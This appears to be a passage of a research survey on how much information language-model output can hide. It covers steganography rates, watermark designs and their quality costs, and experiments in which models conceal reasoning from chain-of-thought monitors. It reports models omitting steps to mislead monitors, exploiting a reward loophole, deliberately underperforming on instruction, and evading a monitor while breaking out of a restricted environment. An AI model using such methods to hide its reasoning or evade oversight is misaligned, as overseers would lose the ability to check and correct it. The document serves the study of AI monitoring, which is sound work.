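| Kind of text | Entropy (bits per token) | Entropy used | Hidden bits per 1,000 tokens |
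|---|---|---|---|
| Web text continued by a base model (Llama 2) | 3.5 | About 100% | About 3,500 |
| Chinese social-media text (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen2) | 1.4–3.7 | 92–94% | 1,260–3,490 |
| Answers to English questions and instructions (same three models) | 0.67–2.1 | 91–99% | 660–1,880 |
| Chain of thought (QwQ-32B) | About 1.2 | 98% (assumed) | About 1,200 |

The last row is a calculation, since nobody hid anything in those chains of thought. The others are rates that the programs achieved.

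At the lowest measured rate for English answers, a 256-bit key would fit in about 390 tokens, or roughly 300 words. Hiding a single yes-or-no answer would take only a token or two on average. Chains of thought from QwQ-32B averaged about 11,450 tokens. Each could hide about 13,500 bits, which is about 1.7 kilobytes, or nearly 300 words of uncompressed English.

Code and mathematics can probably carry fewer hidden bits per token than prose. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that the lowest-entropy tokens in chains of thought were often word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions, while the highest-entropy tokens tended to connect one step of the reasoning to the next. Once a programmer has decided what a line should do, the syntax leaves few choices, though names and comments leave more. Similarly, an equation leaves fewer choices than the sentences around it.

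None of the hiding tests reported code or mathematics separately, so a figure for either needs an assumption. If a program averaged 0.2 bits of entropy per token, 1,000 tokens could hide slightly under 200 bits at 98 per cent efficiency, and at 0.05 bits per token they could hide about 49. A mathematical solution with a long written explanation might come closer to the figure for chains of thought, but a numerical answer alone would hold almost nothing if the model gave it a probability near 1. Even at 0.05 bits per token, a 20,000-token program could hold nearly 1,000 bits, which is enough for a short message.

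The averages also depend on the prompts and the length of the replies. Qwen2 had an entropy of 2.1 bits per token in the test of adaptive dynamic sampling but 1.6 in the test of list decoding, although both tests used a temperature of 1 and similar English prompts. All three chat models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Many providers don't reveal their models' output probabilities, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat these measurements on the leading models of 2026.

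### Software did the hiding

In all these tests, a separate program did the hiding, and the model only supplied probabilities or samples. The rates therefore apply to a person or program that controls the sampling. They don't measure how much a model could hide if it did the encoding itself.

The receiver also had favourable conditions, because its computer could reproduce the sender's probabilities or draws. According to the adaptive dynamic sampling paper, the method is most reliable when users run the model themselves, because companies that offer seeds promise only a best effort to repeat the same output.

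The hidden messages were random bits unrelated to the visible text, so these rates don't apply to encoded reasoning. The fact that a program can hide 1,000 random bits in an essay doesn't show that the model could carry out even one step of a hidden calculation in that essay.

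## What watermarks in deployed products show about quality

The tests of hiding programs measured fluency but didn't grade the replies, and watermarks provide some of the missing evidence. A text watermark is a hidden signal that a provider puts in its model's output to mark it as machine-made. The provider detects the signal with a secret key, and readers aren't supposed to notice it, so it is a kind of steganography with a very short message. Google adds a watermark to replies from its Gemini chatbot, so millions of people have used watermarked text. Researchers have also graded watermarked text on mathematics, medical questions and factual accuracy.

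### Raising the probability of secret words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known design that changes the model's probabilities. Before each token, a program uses the key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token and then samples as usual. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ. A detector, which needs neither the model nor the prompt, rebuilds the lists from the key and counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in unmarked text will be green, and watermarked text will have more.

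Suppose a model gives "rose" a probability of 0.9 and "fell" 0.1, and "rose" is correct. A watermark with δ = 2 changes the odds by a factor of about 7.4. If "rose" is green and "fell" is red, the probability of "rose" rises to 0.985. If the colours are reversed, it drops to 0.549. The average across these cases is 0.767, so the wrong word appears 23 per cent of the time instead of 10. If the model had been 99.9 per cent sure of "rose", errors would have risen only from 0.1 to about 0.4 per cent. If the two words were equally good synonyms, the watermark would do no harm.

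### Replacing the sampler's random numbers

The second design does not change the probabilities. To choose between "rose" and "fell", ordinary software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and picks "rose" if u is 0.9 or less. The watermarking program instead computes u from the key and, usually, the last few tokens. u looks random to anyone without the key, so "rose" still appears 90 per cent of the time.

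The detector recomputes each u and checks whether the words fit it. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, give a score for a choice between two tokens: ln(1/u) if the text contains the first and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it contains the second. In watermarked text, "fell" appears only when u is above 0.9, which makes its score large. Text written without the key averages 1 point per choice, while watermarked text averages

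1 + H ln 2,

where H is the entropy of the choice in bits. Here H is 0.47, so the average is about 1.33. After about 85 such choices, the total would typically be three standard deviations above that of unmarked text. If the model were certain of the word, H would be zero and the choice would add no evidence.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the watermark in Gemini, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's distribution and pairs them off. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each token in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, and ties are broken at random. The winners are then paired off again with new scores, and the rounds continue until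 one token is left.

In a one-round tournament with two candidates, if the key scores "rose" higher, "rose" wins unless both candidates are "fell", so its probability is 0.99. If the key scores "fell" higher, "rose" wins only when both candidates are "rose", so its probability is 0.81. If the scores tie, the probability stays at 0.9. Since 0.99 and 0.81 average 0.9, the tournament leaves the distribution unchanged on average over keys. With three candidates per match, the corresponding figures are 0.999 and 0.729, and the overall probability of "rose" falls to about 0.88. Google could therefore choose between a version that preserves the distribution and one that is easier to detect but lowers quality, and it deployed the first.

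### The Gemini test

Before deploying SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind tested it on live Gemini traffic. It sent equal random shares of queries to the same model with and without the watermark, and compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate was 0.01 per cent higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02 per cent lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

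The precision of this result depends on how many of the 20 million responses users rated with a thumbs up or down. If users rated one response in a hundred and 80 per cent of the ratings were positive, the margin of error on the difference would be about a third of a percentage point. Ratings are also a coarse measure of quality. Users often can't tell whether an answer is correct, and a loss confined to one kind of task would barely change the average. For example, if the watermark made 2 per cent of mathematics answers worse and mathematics made up 5 per cent of queries, only one response in a thousand would be worse.

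In a smaller test, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers that Gemma 7B, a small Google model, gave to 3,000 questions. They found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness, relevance, grammar or overall quality. The extra computation for the watermark increased the time per token by only 0.57 per cent, from 15.53 to 15.62 milliseconds.

### Facts, medicine and mathematics

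Later studies used harder tests, and some found losses. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, gave models a short passage and asked for facts stated in it, such as dates, amounts and names. They compared 1,000 answers with a watermark to 1,000 without. To make the methods comparable, they adjusted each until its detector caught a set share of watermarked answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of plain ones. On the small model Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by these amounts:

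| Watermark | Designed to preserve the distribution? | Loss when detector catches 50% | Loss at 90% | Loss at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | No | 2.1 points | 12.9 points | 22.3 points |
| SWEET (green list for code, skips predictable tokens) | No | 2.3 points | 15.0 points | 23.1 points |
| Gumbel-max (keyed random numbers) | Yes | 0.6 points | 3.7 points | 5.5 points |
| SynthID-style tournament | Yes | 0.5 points | 2.7 points | 4.8 points |

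The green list did so much damage partly because the model had few other words it could choose without harming these answers. Their perplexity without a watermark was 1.45, or about half a bit of surprise per token. Text this predictable needs a strong watermark to be detectable, and at the 90 per cent level the green list raised perplexity to 13. The harm also depends heavily on which words the watermark affects. When Ye and colleagues exempted words that state facts and readjusted the watermark's strength to keep the same detection rate, the loss fell from 12.9 to 2.4 points.

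The losses for Gumbel-max and the tournament are harder to explain, because a watermark that preserves the distribution can't lower accuracy on average. Ye and colleagues argue that each watermarked choice becomes part of the text the model reads next and may lead it away from the facts. But ordinary random choices do this equally often. In a further test of a watermark that should also preserve the distribution, 7.1 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.5 per cent from wrong to right. This gap of 3.6 points is larger than the roughly 2 points that chance would explain in 1,000 pairs if both sets of answers came from the same distribution.

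Something in the tests probably changed the model's output distribution. Standard Gumbel-max sampling has no strength setting, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers adjusted it to reach each detection rate. Using one key throughout could also have repeatedly favoured the same wrong words. The results are a warning about watermarks in practice, but they don't contradict the proof.

Fluency measures can miss factual errors. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, an answer with a SynthID-style watermark gave the name of a court case as "Doe v. Smithson" instead of "Doe v. Smith", yet had a lower (better) perplexity than the correct answer.

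Watermarking a reasoning model's chain of thought seems to have little effect on its accuracy, but it can make the model write more. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested four such models on medical questions, comparing a watermark on the final answer alone with one on both the reasoning and the answer. With δ = 5, which multiplies the odds of green tokens by about 150, marking both made the total output 36 to 69 per cent longer. Ratings of the reasoning's efficiency and terminology fell substantially, but the accuracy of the diagnoses hardly changed.

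*Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) tested a watermark designed for reasoning models on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A version of DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.34 per cent with the watermark and 71.52 per cent without it. This difference is negligible, since one question in a 30-question exam is worth 3.3 points. The watermark was still easy to detect.

Code has low entropy, so it is probably more like the short factual answers than like long mathematical explanations. A watermark that preserves the distribution can add little evidence to code, and a green list strong enough to detect may introduce an error into the program.

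### What happens when the key repeats

Reusing a key can lower quality when someone needs several different replies, as with the ten identical drafts described earlier. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. By default, vLLM's watermark computes its random numbers from the key and the last four tokens of the reply so far. If the same four tokens appear in a row in two replies, the watermark uses the same random numbers to choose the next token in both.

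This matters because many applications ask for ten answers and take the most common one. On short trivia questions, the watermark made all ten answers identical in 99.9 per cent of requests, compared with 36 per cent without it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the solutions varied more, but many contained the same stock phrase just before the answer, so the model used the same random numbers when choosing the answer. The accuracy of the majority answer fell from 92.8 to 90.7 per cent, and to 88.3 per cent when the model had to use a fixed data format. The size of the majority also became a less useful indication of whether the answer was correct, and on the trivia questions it no longer gave any indication.

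Two remedies make the replies independent again but weaken detection. In the fixed-format mathematics test, the detector caught 51.6 per cent of replies with the default watermark. The first remedy gives each of the ten replies a separate key, which means the detector has to try every key, and it caught 33.1 per cent. The second leaves out the watermark wherever another reply has already used the same four tokens, and the detector caught 28.6 per cent. Guo and colleagues' own method computes the random numbers from a more varied selection of earlier tokens, so fewer positions reuse the same ones. This raised the share of watermarked tokens in these replies from 53 to 68 per cent while keeping the replies independent.

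Repetition can also reveal the watermark to a user who has no key. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, developed tests that need only ordinary replies. One of their targets was a scheme that stores a long list of secret random numbers and starts each reply at a random place in the list. Starting twice from the same place with the same prompt gives the same reply. If the list has K places, the expected number of different replies to n identical queries is

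K[1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ].

With a list of 256 numbers, 1,000 queries would produce about 251 different replies, and with a list of 2,048, about 791. Without a watermark, nearly all 1,000 replies to an open-ended prompt would differ. The test detected both versions of the watermark on every model tried.

A longer list delays the problem. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that the list must grow faster than mT², where m is the maximum length of a reply and T is the number of queries. T is squared because any two replies might overlap, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies. For a million replies of 1,000 tokens, mT² is 10¹⁵. A longer list also slows detection, because the detector has to search it.

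Watermarks that compute their numbers from recent tokens have a similar weakness. A user can keep those tokens the same, change the text before them, and check whether the model's next choice is biased the same way each time. Gloaguen and colleagues used this kind of test to detect SynthID-Text on Gemma 7B. They estimated that the test would cost less than $3 at GPT-4o's prices at the time. They found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro when they tested these models through their APIs.

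Detecting a watermark in this way doesn't mean any one reply is worse, because the detection relies on a pattern across many replies.

### Undetectable watermarks

Christ and colleagues proved that a watermark can avoid these problems if the replies contain enough randomness. Their definition of "undetectable" requires that no feasible computation can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if a user sends as many prompts as is practical and chooses each one after seeing earlier replies. As with computational security, no feasible test can then find a loss of quality, and here this holds even across many replies. If the provider published the key, anyone could detect the watermark, but the text would be no worse by any measure of quality that doesn't depend on the key.

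Their simplest construction requires a reply to have a min-entropy of at least 5λ bits, where λ is a security parameter and larger values give more protection. The min-entropy is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely reply, so it is high only if every possible reply is unlikely. As in Hopper and colleagues' scheme, the program keeps drawing replies until a keyed function gives the right bits, here a string of zeros. Because the same reply almost never appears twice, the function's outputs look like fresh coin flips, and selecting on them doesn't favour any kind of reply.

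Ordinary entropy is an average over all of a model's replies, so it doesn't show how many of them can carry an undetectable watermark. A model might give the same short reply 99 per cent of the time and a very long random one otherwise. Its entropy could be arbitrarily large, yet an undetectable watermark could mark only about 1 per cent of its replies. Christ and colleagues therefore use the empirical entropy of each reply, which is −log₂ of that reply's probability, and leave predictable replies unmarked.

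Their main construction works token by token and needs no repeated draws:

1. The program begins the reply with truly random choices and adds up their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ bits, the program combines the text so far with the key to compute the random numbers for the rest of the reply.
3. The detector tries each possible opening of the text and checks whether the remaining words fit the numbers that opening would give.

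Two replies will almost never share an opening with so much randomness in it, so the numbers don't repeat. For a typical security level of 128 bits, the opening would take about 190 tokens, given the 0.67 bits of entropy per token measured in Llama 3's answers. The rest of the reply must also contain enough entropy for detection, an amount that grows with the square root of the reply's length. Christ and colleagues prove that some requirement of this kind is unavoidable. If a scheme regularly marks replies with only t bits of empirical entropy, a user can expose it with a number of queries that grows exponentially with t.

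This first scheme also needs a long stretch of text to survive unedited. Later schemes tolerate scattered edits, but with large vocabularies they required many tokens to have much more entropy than tokens from chat models usually do. Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, reduced the requirement to one bit of entropy in a fixed share of the tokens. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, their watermark can survive even if almost half the tokens are randomly replaced.

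### From one bit to many

The watermarks discussed so far can be used only to tell whether a particular provider's model wrote the text. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as a user's identity or the time of writing. *SimpleMark* (2026) describes a "fundamental tension" in that a longer message generally requires a larger change to the model's probabilities. This is true of methods that work by shifting those probabilities. According to *PURA* (2026), such methods recover long messages well, but text quality falls as the message gets longer.

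Not every method of hiding information lowers quality, since a coupling can carry a message without changing the model's output distribution. Several multi-bit watermarks from 2026 preserve the distribution, including PURA's own. *MC²Mark* (2026) preserves it even for long messages, unlike earlier schemes with error correction. *ArcMark* (2026) derives a formula for the most bits per token that a distribution-preserving watermark can carry, and finds that perplexity and task performance are nearly the same as for unwatermarked text.

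For these methods, a longer message requires more text or leads to more decoding errors. *WeaveMark* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recovered a 32-bit message in full from 89.8 per cent of 200-token texts, compared with 20.8 per cent for an earlier method, and reported no loss of text quality. It still recovered 86 per cent of 16-bit messages after a tenth of the tokens were replaced. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested messages of up to 64 bits. Its method recovered messages more accurately than eight others, and its advantage was largest for long messages and for settings that changed the text least.

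These payloads are small. WeaveMark's 32 bits in 200 tokens come to 0.16 bits per token, while the best hiding programs achieved 0.67 even on Llama 3's predictable English answers, or about 134 bits in 200 tokens. A watermark carries less partly because its detector usually doesn't have the prompt and so can't recompute the model's probabilities, and partly because it has to repeat information for the message to survive editing. Finding no measurable quality loss at 32 bits is therefore weaker evidence about messages that use nearly all the available entropy.

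As with the hiding programs, separate software does all the hiding in a watermarked product, and the provider runs that software. No watermark test has therefore measured how much quality a model's output would lose if the model hid a message itself while also doing its task.

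## Experiments in which a model must keep its own reasoning hidden

The hiding programs and watermarks start with a finished message and can read the model's exact probabilities. A model that hides its own reasoning has neither advantage. It has to work out each hidden step itself, and it also has to devise a code unless it is given one.

A model's output usually has enough room to hide its reasoning. For example, solving 32u + 4 = 3044 means subtracting 4 to get 3040, then dividing by 32 to get 95. Recording a four-digit number such as 3040 takes about 13 bits. At the 0.67 bits per token measured in Llama 3's answers, a program could hide that number in about 20 tokens. A model would still have to calculate 3040 itself and then choose those tokens without a program to track what each one encodes.

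Mistakes also do more damage in hidden reasoning than in a hidden message, because an error in one step spoils every later step that depends on it, while an error in a message may spoil only one word. If a model got each hidden step right 92 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get ten steps in a row right only 43 per cent of the time.

A model may score low in such a test because it has to do two tasks at once or follow a strange rule about wording, and not because it has to hide information. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare the hidden version with one where the model does both tasks openly, and with one where it follows the same wording rule but encodes nothing useful. Roger and Greenblatt made the second comparison by choosing the wording at random.

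### Counting in code

Artem Karpov's *NEST* tested 28 models from six families, including Claude, GPT and Grok. In the main test, a model answered an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while encoding a sequence of evenly spaced numbers in its wording. The prompt supplied the code. Karpov switched off the models' separate reasoning mode where he could, so they had to rely on the visible text.

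Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, did best on the shortest sequences:

| Digits to hide | Numbers correct | Whole sequence correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 92% | 54% |
| 8 | 78% | 54% |
| 16 | 29% | 0% |
| 26 | 19% | 0% |

Ordinary text would match a given digit by chance about 6 per cent of the time and a whole four-digit sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. The ability is therefore real, but it declines quickly as the sequence gets longer. The model also hid only one digit per sentence, which is at most 3.3 bits, while a program could hide as much in about five tokens of Llama 3's text.

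The two figures for four digits aren't quite consistent. Four digits make at most four numbers, so a single wrong number lowers a reply's score by at least 25 points. If 46 per cent of replies contained a wrong number, the average couldn't be above 89 per cent. Some replies probably contained all the right numbers followed by extra text that prevented an exact match.

The prompt gives the starting number and the interval, so counting requires very little reasoning. Most of the decline with length must therefore come from the difficulty of maintaining the code while writing sensible sentences. Karpov treats the task as a minimum requirement, since a model that can't count in code can't do anything harder in it.

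Karpov tested harder hidden tasks by asking five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to solve arithmetic or school mathematics problems in a hidden code while answering an unrelated question. In 83 trials, no model both solved the problem and encoded the solution. The true success rate for this mix of models and problems is therefore probably below about 4 per cent, though an individual model's rate could be higher. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer twice, but its encoding failed both times, so it had probably done the calculation in its internal activations.

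These failures had different causes. Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, while Grok 4.1 refused. Others encoded something but got the mathematics wrong, or wrote text that looked coded but meant nothing. Only the failures of models that seriously attempted the task show that computing through a code is hard.

*NEST* also leaves open whether the visible answers got worse. Its four scores cover the accuracy of the code, the accuracy of the hidden task, whether a monitor noticed, and whether the model tried at all. None of them measures the quality of the advice about coffee. The loss of quality in these trials was in the hidden work, and a monitor reading a good answer about coffee could not tell that a hidden calculation had failed unless the visible task depended on its result.

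Karpov compared the mathematics results with the models' accuracy when they reasoned openly, when they answered immediately, and when they first wrote 200 full stops. The full stops test whether extra tokens that contain no information help. But the models didn't do both tasks openly in any of these comparisons, so the results don't separate the accuracy lost through concealment from the accuracy lost through doing two tasks under an odd rule.

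### Unreadable reasoning and innocent-looking reasoning

A model could also reason in a cipher, which anyone can see is not ordinary text. This should be easier than hiding the reasoning in text that looks ordinary, because the words don't also have to make sense to a reader. But a monitor can still flag the text as unreadable.

Even this easier version has lowered accuracy. In *All Code, No Thought* (2025), Guo, Sleight and Roger tested whether models could reason in ciphered language. *NEST* describes the result as strong evidence that models can't do so effectively and stay accurate, except in trivial ciphers. The models had no cover story to write, so that can't explain the loss, but unfamiliarity could. Models have seen a great deal of reasoning in English and very little in most ciphers, so the loss may reflect how poorly they reason in a rare notation rather than the effect of secrecy.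 Training on a notation could reduce that loss.

Models have hidden their reasoning in innocent-looking text only on very simple problems. *NEST* cites an experiment in which McCarthy and colleagues trained models to do this on coin-flip and arithmetic tasks. In *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, models that received only instructions could not do it in a simple maze.

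Using foreign languages does not hide a model's reasoning, at least from a monitor that is itself a language model. In one experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), the prompt encouraged a model to reason in several languages. The model did, and the monitor read them without difficulty.

Strange reasoning may be shorthand rather than a code. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for the model, reports tests by AISI, the British government institute. The testers found that GPT-6 Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier OpenAI models and more often uses phrases with no clear meaning. They could generally follow its reasoning and expected that some of the odd phrases would make sense with more context. Such shorthand makes monitoring harder without lowering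 the model's scores, but it is not evidence that the model is hiding anything.

### What happens when a model leaves out steps

Instead of encoding a step, a model can leave it out of the text and carry it out internally. Anwar and colleagues studied this with both a theorem and a set of training experiments. The theorem concerns how much a monitor gains from reading the reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the fact the monitor wants to know, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. An ideal monitor that sees the prompt and the reasoning is more accurate than one that sees only the prompt by an amount δ, where

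0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information the reasoning gives about Y beyond what the prompt gives, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For example, if the reasoning gives 0.005 nats of information about cheating, reading it can improve the monitor's accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. If the model leaves out everything relevant, reading the reasoning can't improve the monitor's accuracy at all, however clear the text is.

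The theorem also shows why a model's need to reason in writing doesn't guarantee that a monitor can catch it misbehaving. For example, reasoning that settles the names of a program's variables gives information about the output, but none about whether the program cheats. A real monitor can also do worse than the ideal one if it can't interpret the reasoning, perhaps because it is encoded, or if it understands the reasoning but judges it badly.

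The most direct measurement of the loss of accuracy comes from simple equations like the one above. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model that needed written reasoning to solve them. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model reached almost 100 per cent accuracy and wrote about 150 tokens per problem. In a second group of runs, training also rewarded the model when a monitor read its reasoning and predicted that its answer would be wrong. The model learned to leave out steps, and the monitor then predicted a wrong answer nearly every time. Accuracy fell to about 60 per cent, and the text shrank to about 100 tokens.

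This comparison is better than *NEST* at isolating the effect of the pressure to mislead the monitor, because the model and the equations were the same and there was no unrelated cover question. Longer or better training might have found a strategy that lost less accuracy, since the researchers ran only three or four training runs of each kind. The monitor also noticed the omissions, which is why it predicted failure, so a monitor looking for gaps could have treated them as suspicious.

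A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, misled the monitor almost completely and kept its accuracy high. Adding a reward for informative reasoning raised its accuracy further, so hiding may still have lowered its accuracy somewhat. When the researchers warned the monitor that steps might be missing, the 7B model took much longer to learn to mislead it, but eventually did so about 90 per cent of the time. The 40-point loss therefore reflects the limits of what a very small model could calculate internally, rather than a loss that every model would suffer by omitting steps.

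In five more runs, the researchers gave the 3B model a reward for reasoning that made its own answer more predictable. In one run, the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor and reached nearly perfect accuracy with about 400 tokens of clear reasoning. In three others, it partly succeeded at both aims, sometimes by including mistakes in the text that it ignored when it answered. In the last run, the model developed reasoning that the monitor couldn't read, and its accuracy collapsed. The size of that drop is not a reliable measure of how much encoding lowers accuracy, because it comes from a single run that also gave the monitor a different instruction. Encoded reasoning that worked would have earned more reward than any of these outcomes, but training never found it.

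Hiding reasoning reduced the reward much less when there was little to calculate. In other experiments, the researchers left a loophole in the task. In the mathematics version, any negative answer earned full marks. Models trained only to score well on this task, or on another that involved translating theorems into a formal language, learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then use the loophole. They lost no reward, because choosing to write a negative number takes almost no computation, but their answers were worse because they were wrong.

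A model used as a judge rated the readability of this reasoning close to 4 out of 4 in all the tasks. It rated completeness only about 1 in the theorem task and about 2.1 in the mathematics task. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor raised the completeness rating in mathematics to about 3.3, but the monitor became less accurate. Reasoning can therefore look more thorough while becoming less informative about what the monitor is meant to detect.

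### Hidden mathematics in GPT-6 Astra

In 2026, OpenAI ran a harder version of the *NEST* experiment on two of its own models, GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. While working on software tasks, the models also had to solve a mathematics problem and hide the numerical answer in their code. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve the problems, so it couldn't do them without writing out its reasoning.

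Neither model could solve the problems without being detected. Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve when they were its only task. Astra solved those problems but did the work where the monitor could see it, and the monitor caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra is unlikely to be able to do complex reasoning in code.

Sol's failures may come from hiding the side task or from the burden of doing two tasks at once, because OpenAI compared a secret side task done during coding work with an open task done alone. Having Sol do the side task openly during the coding work would separate the two effects. The published results also don't include the quality of the code, so they don't show whether the visible work got worse.

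The monitor had an advantage because it was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics. *Astra is hard to monitor* raises a more basic objection to OpenAI's conclusion, which is that a plan may require a lot of written reasoning but little that is incriminating. It compares the model to a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police read. She can still write down train times and the price of eggs, as long as she keeps the purpose of the trip to herself. A model solving an irrelevant mathematics problem can't do the same, because every step looks irrelevant, but in many other tasks it can, and the incriminating part might be short enough to leave unwritten.

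In a test where Astra had to break out of a restricted environment during ordinary coding work, it most often evaded a monitor that read only its reasoning when that reasoning was short. When it reasoned longer, it was more likely to mention what it was doing. A monitor that also saw its actions caught every successful attempt. A model that keeps its reasoning short to avoid detection gives up whatever accuracy longer reasoning would have added, though this test doesn't measure that loss.

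A fall in quality did not reliably alert a monitor either. OpenAI told both models to deliberately do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, so the fall in accuracy from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent was intended, not a side effect of hiding. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's intentional errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's.

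### Solving problems without written working

A model has less reasoning to encode in its output if it can solve problems without writing out every step. Researchers measure this ability with the no-chain-of-thought time horizon. A model with a horizon of three minutes can solve, without any written reasoning, half of the problems that take a typical person three minutes.

To estimate it, researchers first record or estimate how long people take on each problem. They then ask the model for an immediate answer and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. In the form used for GPT-6 Astra, the curve is

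p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^a),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon, a sets how steeply success falls, and p is the success rate after a correction for lucky guesses. When t equals h, p is one half.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 sets of problems from different fields. It estimated a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* later tested Astra on 37 problem sets from the same line of work. It gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes and a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The researchers had earlier forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

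The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about problems that Astra was never given. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the problem sets, so the tests had too few hard problems to show where it starts to fail. For the sets with short answers, a curve fitted only to the real data gives a horizon of 2.5 hours, with almost no upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of problems that would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would solve none of them. That lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. With one imaginary set instead of ten, the estimate is over an hour, and with twenty it is between 13 and 28 minutes, depending on how long the problems are.

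One commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict zero success on such problems. The researchers replied that a curve fitted to near-perfect scores isn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles. For example, it solved 31 per cent of the sudokus. Without the problem sets that Astra nearly always solved, the horizon is about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because those sets were the easiest for it. A single horizon also leaves out most of the variation between problem sets. Sixteen sets gave usable estimates individually, and these ranged from 15 seconds for one kind of number puzzle to 2.6 hours, with a median of only two or three minutes.

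A model solves problems at its horizon only about half the time. The fitted curve with a horizon of 19 minutes has a = 0.55, which implies a success rate of about 84 per cent on one-minute problems, 67 per cent on five-minute problems and 34 per cent on hour-long ones. To be right 80 per cent of the time, Astra would have to keep to problems that take people about a minute and a half. A model that relied on unwritten reasoning for something important would therefore often fail on problems well within its horizon. Measuring how much of this failure is caused by hiding would require the same model's scores on the same problems with written working.

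AISI's estimates cover only competition mathematics. Its September tests, which OpenAI published with the model, put Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. In December, AISI published an update, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report on the update, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives new figures of about 40 minutes for Astra and at most about 6 for any model tested before it.

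Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.5 without written working. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 got 39 per cent right and Astra got 77. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, they got 28 and 92 per cent. Part of the gain may come from a new instruction that the researchers wrote for Astra because it discouraged reasoning more effectively. The estimate of GPT-5.5's time horizon is also uncertain. It could be from under a minute to about an hour, which overlaps with Astra's range.

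Extra text can help a model calculate even when it contains no clue to the answer, because it gives the model more tokens over which to compute. Adding 500 counting numbers to the prompt raised Astra's success rate on competition mathematics by about 12 points, though on one other test filler lowered the score by between 4 and 14 points. A model that writes a long, irrelevant passage and then answers correctly may therefore not have encoded any reasoning in the passage, which is why *NEST* included a filler comparison.

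### Recurrent depth and control over the reasoning text

Astra's recurrent depth may account for some of its ability to work without writing. A model with recurrent depth runs some of its layers more than once for each token, so it can do more steps of a calculation without writing them down. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI thinks the effect on monitorability is minimal. The company attributes the decline in monitorability to a general rise in capability, not to the design or to any direct training pressure on the reasoning text.

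According to the commentary, this is probably not the whole explanation. Its estimate based on Astra's general ability would have been a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. Both explanations are plausible, because OpenAI's November study found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning, and that some design changes have the same effect. Separating the two for Astra would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model that has no recurrent depth. Part of the jump might also not be real if the test problems were in the training data.

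The same study found that training can increase models' control over what their reasoning mentions. In AISI's September test of this ability, Astra obeyed a restriction on its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. Control weakened as the reasoning got longer. According to 凤凰网科技, even recent models have difficulty keeping something out of reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. The percentages don't measure whether the models' answers got worse.

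### Instructed hiding, unprompted hiding and newer models

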